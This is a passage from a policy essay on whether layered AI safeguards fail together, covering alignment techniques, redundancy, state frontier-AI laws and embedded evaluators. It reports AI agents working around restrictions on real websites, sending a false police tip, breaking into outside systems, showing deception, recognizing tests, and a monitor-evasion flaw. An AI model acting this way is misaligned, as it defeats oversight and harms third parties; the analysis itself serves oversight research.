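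Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the main techniques for aligning AI, so Dung and Mai reasoned about which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI, or from a supervisor weaker than the model (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the combined result. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

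| Condition | Techniques it may defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the extra cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early on to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
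| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Training on one narrow bad behavior causes broad misbehavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behavior in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

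Iterated amplification appears twice as unclear because Dung and Mai's own table clears it of deception and collusion while their text does not.

The three feedback methods share five of the seven weaknesses. They are also inexpensive and fit the way companies already train models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share fewer weaknesses with them, but are so expensive or reduce performance so much that Dung and Mai doubt private companies will adopt them. Competition therefore pushes developers toward techniques that are likely to fail together. The most promising combination is debate with representation engineering, because each can withstand nearly every problem that could defeat the other. Both can still fail if a model's behavior carries over badly to new situations. In 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained with debate.

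Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory. It identifies conditions that could plausibly defeat a technique, but doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are or how often two techniques would fail together, so it can't supply the numbers for the calculation above. It also leaves out monitoring, testing and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they work so differently. The analysis gives good reason not to count three feedback methods as three separate safeguards, but it offers little evidence about whether laws or treaties would fail at the same time.

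### When an added safeguard raises the risk

A redundant safeguard can cause an accident as well as waste money, as happened at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. In 1959, engineers installed pieces of zirconium at the bottom of the reactor to limit the damage from a meltdown. One piece later broke off and blocked 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted on 5 October 1966 (Touran 2022). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, the reactor hadn't needed the zirconium.

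The political scientist Scott Sagan studied how this happens in organizations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear power plants, weapons facilities and storage sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards could mean less security, for three reasons:

- Common-mode error: an extra component can introduce a fault that disables everything. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but every engine added is another that could catch fire and bring down the plane. At a nuclear site, every new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers.
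- Shirking: people make less effort when they believe that somebody else will do the job.
- Overcompensation: people who feel safer take more risks. Managers who trust their guards may open more dangerous facilities or run the existing ones harder.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

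How often extra guards backfire depends heavily on the assumptions, as Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards succeed 84% of the time, five only 56%, and six never. Bunn changed only one assumption, so that each new guard reduces the others' remaining effectiveness by 15%. Five guards then succeed 92% of the time. No public data could settle which version is closer to the truth.

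Bunn also lists advantages of a larger guard force. Guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and a site with enough guards can require two people to be present for critical tasks, which limits what a single traitor can do. But interviews at some US plants suggested that the rush to strengthen security after 2001 had left guards overtired and weakened background checks, so haste may have done more damage there than the size of the force.

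Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Only common-mode error made security fall as managers hired more guards. Shirking wasted guards and made infiltration worse, while overcompensation left sites close to the point where infiltrators could overwhelm them. The shirking result depends on the assumption that guards never stop trying altogether, so it doesn't refute Sagan's illustration.

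AI agents can shirk too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

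The teams usually made worse choices for the patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and no more than about five for the other two models. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. The teams tested the finished program less often, noticed less often that it was missing patients, and were less likely to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviors.

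More checking didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent with authority to change anyone's code. On a second task, a program that recommends news articles, the gaps were only 3 to 17 points, and diffused responsibility explained them less well. The study also used no models from other companies.

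This result is only a partial guide to how companies, auditors and ministries behave. Like the agents, each has a limited job and can assume that someone else is checking the whole, and Suleyman's "we" resembles the instruction that made every programmer responsible. But the agents all ran on the same model, so they were probably more alike than any set of institutions, and they couldn't be sued or voted out for ignoring a problem. The biggest difference is that the experimenters could appoint a safety lead by changing a prompt, while nobody has the power to appoint one over several companies and governments. The study makes it more plausible that layers need a coordinator, as premise 5 requires, but it doesn't show how to get one.

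AI safety work has also caused harm outside the laboratory. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July through a site about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer, but they will probably reveal less about how a model behaves online.

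A hurried patch can also break the system it is meant to protect, and AI has found so many software flaws that organizations are racing to patch them. In November 2026, the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency, according to the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Neither this outage nor the false tip proves that the safeguard involved increased risk overall. An attacker might have done much more harm through an unpatched flaw, and an untested model might have done worse than send a false tip.

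### One set of tests beneath several layers

Several of Suleyman's layers depend on the same tests of what models can do, even though the layers look more varied than seven training techniques or 27 versions of one program. Safety frameworks and audits rely on these tests. So do a licensing law, which has to specify which models need a license, and a treaty on pacing, which has to define what counts as too fast. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the model can get through these layers even when everyone follows the rules.

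The tests are becoming harder to run well. The nonprofit evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the models had nearly outgrown the tasks, so the tasks could hardly distinguish one strong model from another.

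*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". AI isn't yet much help in building better tests. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

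*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the speed of progress was robust but the individual time horizons were not. A systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model with a measured horizon of 24 hours might really have one of 10 hours or 55. If a law and a treaty both set their threshold at 24 hours, the same error would affect both.

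Models that recognize tests are a more serious problem, and Bengio and colleagues found that they had become more common. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass the company's own evaluation, an auditor's repeat of it and an international inspection. Adding inspectors would help little if they all used tests that the model could recognize.

The layers also get much of their information from a few companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material, but outsiders could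 check only part of its reasoning. If legislators and diplomats both rely on that assessment, any mistake in it will mislead both.

Commercial pressure is another shared cause of failure. It affects auditors and governments as well as developers, since an auditor needs the developer's cooperation and a government may fear losing investment. A well-funded auditor or a court can resist the pressure better than a company in a close race, but it may peak for all of them at the same time. If a rival pulled ahead, the company would want to shorten its tests just when its government had the most reason to relax oversight.

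So premise 2 is only partly true. A court and an output filter have different weaknesses, so each may well stop something that the other misses. But a program whose audits, laws and treaties all use the same tests has less protection than you would expect from five layers.

### How to make failures less alike

Partly independent safeguards are still well worth having. In the example with three safeguards, the chance that all three would fail was 1.1%, compared with 10% for each one alone. The practical goal is to bring the 1.1% closer to 0.1%.

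Knight and Leveson suggest learning from hardware engineers, who search for faults that could disable several components at once and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different. Someone could do the same for AI by listing the tests, data and funding sources behind each layer and looking for any that appear more than once. An auditor who repeats the company's test will mostly repeat its mistakes, so writing new tests or studying records of what the model did in real use offers a better chance of finding something the company missed.

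Some safeguards, such as controls on the materials for a biological weapon, work equally well whether or not an evaluator noticed that a model could help build one. These measures may be weak on their own, but even a safeguard that fails half the time is valuable if it fails for different reasons than the others. Dung and Mai also propose public funding for expensive techniques such as Scientist AI, since a public project doesn't have to keep up with competitors in the same way. Commercial pressure would then have less influence on the choice of technique, though a government racing another country might feel a similar pressure.

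Sagan's mechanisms need different remedies. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, adding guards stopped backfiring when managers got better at supervising them at the same time. For AI, that would mean putting access controls on a new auditor or monitoring system before letting it operate throughout a company. Two-person rules would also help.

Bunn recommends exercises to find out what works. US nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with harmless weapons, and he wants them to use the results to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. An exercise for AI could start with a model in which researchers have deliberately hidden a dangerous ability. The company, an outside auditor and a government agency would each examine it without comparing notes. If all three missed the ability, the researchers could find out whether each had missed it for the same reason.

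## How public pressure, company promises and law build on one another

Suleyman's third premise is that each layer supplies something the others need. The best evidence for it comes from the United States. AI companies began writing safety frameworks in 2023, when no law required them, and by July 2026 three states had passed laws requiring them.

### How safety frameworks became state law

California acted first, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, states in its findings that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public. Legislators could make the procedure that companies already used compulsory instead of inventing a new one.

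The main duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have begun to, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework covering ten topics, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic
- what it does to reduce the danger
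- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft

A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

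The developer must then comply with the framework it has published. If it doesn't, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

New York and Illinois adopted the same basic design. New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, also lets a new state office write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws. The three laws therefore cover much the same companies, but differ in their deadlines and in how they check compliance.

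| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
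| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to employees who report a problem |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |

The first two bills were somewhat weakened before they became final. An analysis for the California Assembly records that legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030. The final law does not require them. New York first set its fines at $10 million and $30 million, then reduced them to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely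 with California*. It also dropped audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. Illinois included audits, starting two years earlier than the California draft would have.

### What each layer gave the next

Legislators could model the law on what the companies were already doing. A legislature that tried to write its own tests for dangerous biological knowledge would probably have written bad ones, and they would soon have been out of date. Anthropic's support for SB 53 also made it harder to argue that no developer could accept such a law.

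SB 53 gave the companies' promises some force. A developer that ignored its framework in 2024 risked little more than bad publicity. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Because outsiders can rarely see whether a company keeps its promises, the protection of employees may prove more useful than the fine.

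The states also helped each other. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US market for AI (Dougherty, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that their laws amount to a national standard in practice. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two further laws, which set up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Illinois sets its own requirements for auditors, but it will need enough competent auditors by 2028, and California may help to provide them.

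The laws were also supposed to supply information. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic had asked only for transparency at first. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could use to write stricter rules later, which is the "reports, then licenses" order from the earlier example.

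By June, Amodei thought it was time for stricter rules. He wanted AI to be regulated like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious the risk of AI cyberattacks was. He did not cite any report filed by a developer under SB 53. The stricter rules may well be justified, but his argument is weak evidence that the disclosure laws prepared the way for them.

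SB 53 was meant to give early warning, but it might not even have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, the incident that most alarmed OpenAI's rivals. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, partly because legislators narrowed them to cases of actual harm. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The attack would probably count only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and only if the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

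### September 2026, day by day

The influence of public pressure is harder to trace than the origins of a statute. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Huamani (2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have owned any of his company shares, so he had no financial interest in exaggerating how powerful Anthropic's models were.

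Within hours, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger admitted the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Nine days after the resignation, Coxon's post had 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

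Some House Democrats reacted the same week by asking Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four laboratories endorsed slower development. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published his plan for pacing at 10 a.m. Washington time, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, though he said the details needed work. Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators that day, but Musk and Hassabis announced nothing similar, according to Lau and colleagues.

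Congress did much less. On 15 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the same day that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. By 18 September, the House had gone home until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

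The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

### Did the resignation cause any of this?

The dates fit the explanation that Coxon alarmed the public, the public alarmed Congress, and Congress frightened the companies into slowing down, but they don't prove it. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, faster AI progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, and both predate Coxon's resignation. The same events may have worried Coxon, in which case the resignation and the essay had a common cause.

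Amodei's account isn't decisive either, since a chief executive has little reason to credit a critic who has just left. Mok thinks the leaders' concern was probably real but notes that their statements looked almost coordinated, and that all four had large financial and political interests at stake. Berkowitz suggests that, with elections 51 days away, putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on worse terms. So the pressure could have worked even if nobody at the companies cared about Coxon's argument.

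The order of events can be misleading. Newsom signed his two laws on 9 September, one day after the resignation, but the resignation can't explain them because bills like these take months to pass. The most useful evidence about what prompted Amodei's essay would be a record of when Anthropic first discussed embedded evaluators with METR or another assessor. If those talks began in August, Coxon affected at most the date of the announcement.

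Public pressure probably influenced what the companies said and when, but it did not produce a federal law in September, although the demand for one was unusually public and came from both parties.

### The model that OpenAI held back

The reason for OpenAI's change of conduct later in the month is clearer. On 25 September it paused training of its most capable models, after disclosures that its agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites. Three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more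 deception and difficulty keeping to authorized tasks.

This is the best example in the sequence of one layer acting on what another supplied. The company gave up a planned release because of a finding from the technical layer. Earlier warnings had not had this effect. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' concerns about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

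The Astra results may have been worse than earlier ones, or Altman's public endorsement of pacing about two weeks before may have made them embarrassing to ignore. If the endorsement mattered, the case supports Suleyman even more strongly, because the test results would not have changed the release date without a public promise.

OpenAI paused only briefly, releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), it said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1. Under SB 53, a company that released a model after similar results would risk a fine only if its own framework prohibited the release or it misreported the results.

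### Promises in place of law

A voluntary promise can also weaken the case for a law. Legislators who don't want to regulate can point to the White House accord and say that the companies have dealt with the problem. There is little evidence yet that this has happened. Roll Call found no consensus in Congress two weeks before the accord, and Trump had opposed regulation all along, so the accord did not defeat a law that was about to pass. But it could make a law easier to postpone in 2027.

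David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, suspects nearly the opposite. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry or its strongest companies turn regulation to their own advantage, for example by getting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

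OpenAI partly met the challenge by pausing training 13 days later and then withholding a model. The charge of regulatory capture also doesn't fit the state laws well, since they put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and spare the start-ups that capture would be expected to hurt. But Sacks has a point about the federal proposals. In November, Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward the law he was proposing. If Congress required everyone to do what Anthropic already does, Anthropic would have the least to change.

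That advantage is hard to avoid if companies are to work out which safeguards are practical, because someone has to try them first. It gives legislators a good reason to consult the companies' competitors and critics before copying a rule, but it doesn't mean the rule is bad.

### Weak standards and loosened promises

A law that copies existing practice may also preserve its faults. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds but sets no minimum for how strict they must be. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that Illinois's auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass every audit. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers.

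The best answer to this objection is that the laws have become stricter in some respects since California passed the first one. New York shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois added audits. But AI is improving faster than the laws are tightening. Amodei's forecast range for a swarm that could take over the internet ends in September 2027, before Illinois's first frameworks and audits are due.

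A company can also weaken its promises. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if it couldn't make a more dangerous model safe enough. Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that such a commitment made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

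SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change. It gives a developer 30 days to publish a revised framework and a justification for any material change, but it doesn't forbid weakening the framework. It may encourage vagueness, since a company can be fined for breaking a precise promise but not for failing to make one. If companies made their frameworks less specific to avoid fines, the law would undermine the practice it was built on. Anthropic attributed its change to competition, so this case is not evidence of that effect. Comparing several companies' frameworks from before and after January 2026 would be a better test.

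Amodei argues that competition can also strengthen promises, which he calls a "race to the top". His example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He is drawing on his own experience and gives no figures. He also admits that a company has more of this influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. The February revision suggests that the effect is too weak to sustain a demanding promise. A law that also bound Anthropic's competitors would have removed the reason Kaplan gave.

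### A federal law above the state laws

Congress could pass such a law for the whole country, but it could also override state laws. The White House has already tried to discourage state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, and New York passed its act anyway, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

All three states allow a developer to follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's if the two are substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include audits at least as rigorous as the state's. This condition protects Illinois against a weak federal standard, but Congress could remove that protection by passing a statute that expressly overrides state law.

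Anthropic's position on whether federal law should override state law has been unclear. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company had earlier argued that Congress should do this only with a federal system at least as strict. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

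The draft was also weaker than what Amodei had asked for in June. He had wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, based on an outside assessment, and to authorize and inspect the evaluators. Under the draft, evaluators needed no license, and the government had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

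Whether a federal law would undermine the state laws depends on what it replaces them with. A law that cancelled Illinois's audits and required nothing comparable could well leave risk higher than under the state laws alone. But if it required audits in all 50 states and kept the whistleblower protections, the state laws would have served as a trial run. Congress could avoid most of the danger by setting minimum requirements and letting states go further.

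### The leaders' warnings in court

Public pressure can also reach the companies through the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

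If a court accepts those warnings as evidence against the companies, a developer whose staff publish their estimates of the risk of catastrophe would be easier to sue than one whose staff keep quiet. That could discourage frankness. Legislators and the public would then lose a source of information they have relied on heavily, and one safeguard would have damaged another. Coxon claimed that executives already sounded more cautious in the press than in private. If that is true, the suit could widen the gap.

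SB 53 offers only partial protection against this. An executive who publicly called a model safe while believing otherwise could expose the company to a fine. But someone who declines an interview makes no false statement, and the reports the law requires cover particular models and risks, not what senior staff privately expect. The law's whistleblower protections may not have covered Coxon's post, because they apply to reports made to officials or to responsible people inside the company.

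So far the suit hasn't silenced Amodei, the most prominent defendant. He published the second part of his essay on 30 November, eighteen days after the filing, and again wrote about serious risks and the possibility of losing control of a model. He has a public reputation for such warnings and would lose something by stopping. A more junior researcher has less to gain from speaking, and a company lawyer would probably advise against another reply like Hubinger's.

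## Company secrecy and the norm of openness

AI companies keep information to themselves for three reasons: they fear lawsuits, they want to protect their commercial advantage, and they don't want to help thieves, criminals or hostile states. All three may apply to the same document, but each affects containment differently.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Secrecy that protects against theft and misuse mostly serves containment. A company that keeps a model's weights secret limits how far the model can spread, and can still add safeguards or withdraw the model later. Keeping secret a reliable method of getting past a model's safeguards similarly limits misuse. Neither secret prevents an audit, because an auditor can test the model on the company's premises.

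Commercial secrecy can support pacing but hinder audits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. If a company has found a faster way to train models, keeping it secret slows down rivals, which supports pacing even if the motive is profit. But an auditor may need the same training records. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view because the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocently. An auditor who sees only the finished model could miss those signs.

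Fear of legal or reputational damage rarely helps containment, because it makes companies reluctant to release evidence that their safeguards have failed. Auditors and legislators need that evidence. If a company can hide a failed test, nobody outside the company can find out whether it released the model anyway.

Outsiders can't always tell a company's real reason for secrecy, since a company that wants to avoid embarrassment can say it is worried about hackers. One clue is how the company responds to a request for confidential access. A company that fears hackers can still show a document to a vetted evaluator on a secure computer. This arrangement offers much less protection against lawsuits, because a court may order the evaluator to hand over its records.

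### Who needs to know what

Suleyman wants companies to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are, a much narrower demand than full public disclosure. At least four audiences have a claim to some information, and each could misuse or leak it.

| Audience | What it needs | The danger in telling it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Unreleased models, training records, logs of what AI agents did | Leaks, or staff who later join a rival |
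| Governments | Early warning of dangerous abilities and serious incidents | Officials who use a weakness instead of fixing it |
| Rival laboratories | Accounts of failures they might repeat | Hints on how to build stronger models |
| The public | Conclusions, with enough evidence to judge them | Criminals read public reports too |

A flaw that METR found at Anthropic shows why it matters who is told about a weakness. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at the company attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitoring would probably miss it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without inside knowledge. Anthropic needed to know about it at once, but a public report before the repair would have told anyone with access how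 to avoid the monitors. An AI agent that could search the web might also have read the report.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a way to decide when such a delay is justified. Transluce tells the developer first about a security vulnerability. A flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it is clearly undesirable, gives malicious people meaningful help in causing harm soon, and has a specific, feasible fix. Most problems with a model's behavior don't meet this definition. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, keeping quiet protects the developer's reputation much more than it protects the users.

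### How much developers tell the public

The best measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics, mainly at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, have compiled since 2023. They score each developer on 100 indicators, covering topics like training data, basic facts about the model and how people use it. They ask each company to report on itself, and if it doesn't, they gather the information themselves.

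*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives 13 companies an average transparency score of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, puts the average at 41, four points higher than in 2023. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

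The drop exaggerates how much individual companies changed. The researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025 and added four companies, which averaged only about 22. The other nine averaged about 50. Some of the nine did become much less open by this measure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. The industry lacks a norm of openness if, as the article concludes, disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it and not on industry-wide incentives.

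The index also gives credit for disclosures about copyright and data licenses, which matter for other reasons, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a company contributes to containment. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26. They publish the weights of their models, which gives up the secret that limits a model's spread, but disclose little about how they built them. For containment, it would be better to keep the weights of dangerous models secret and publish the results of safety tests.

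The index came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before any company had embedded evaluators. Companies may have published more since then, and they have begun to show more to a few selected outsiders.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see information that the public can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during internal testing, so the usual check before a public release would have come too late.

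Working on site can also make an audit safer. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote evaluators need passwords and other credentials that thieves can steal over the internet, while a visitor can use a company laptop in a secure room. This design removes much of the conflict in the earlier example, where an auditor undermined a company's security by giving thieves a new way in. Employment rules could also help protect trade secrets. US law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they have supervised. With similar limits on joining a competitor, evaluators might be less likely to pass secrets to a rival than the company's own engineers, who may be free to move to one directly.

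Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most open so far. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access similar to its own staff's. Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their reports, but it can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

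OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors a month later. The terms for two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, are known in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Scope | The risks of Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
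| What the company can have removed | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
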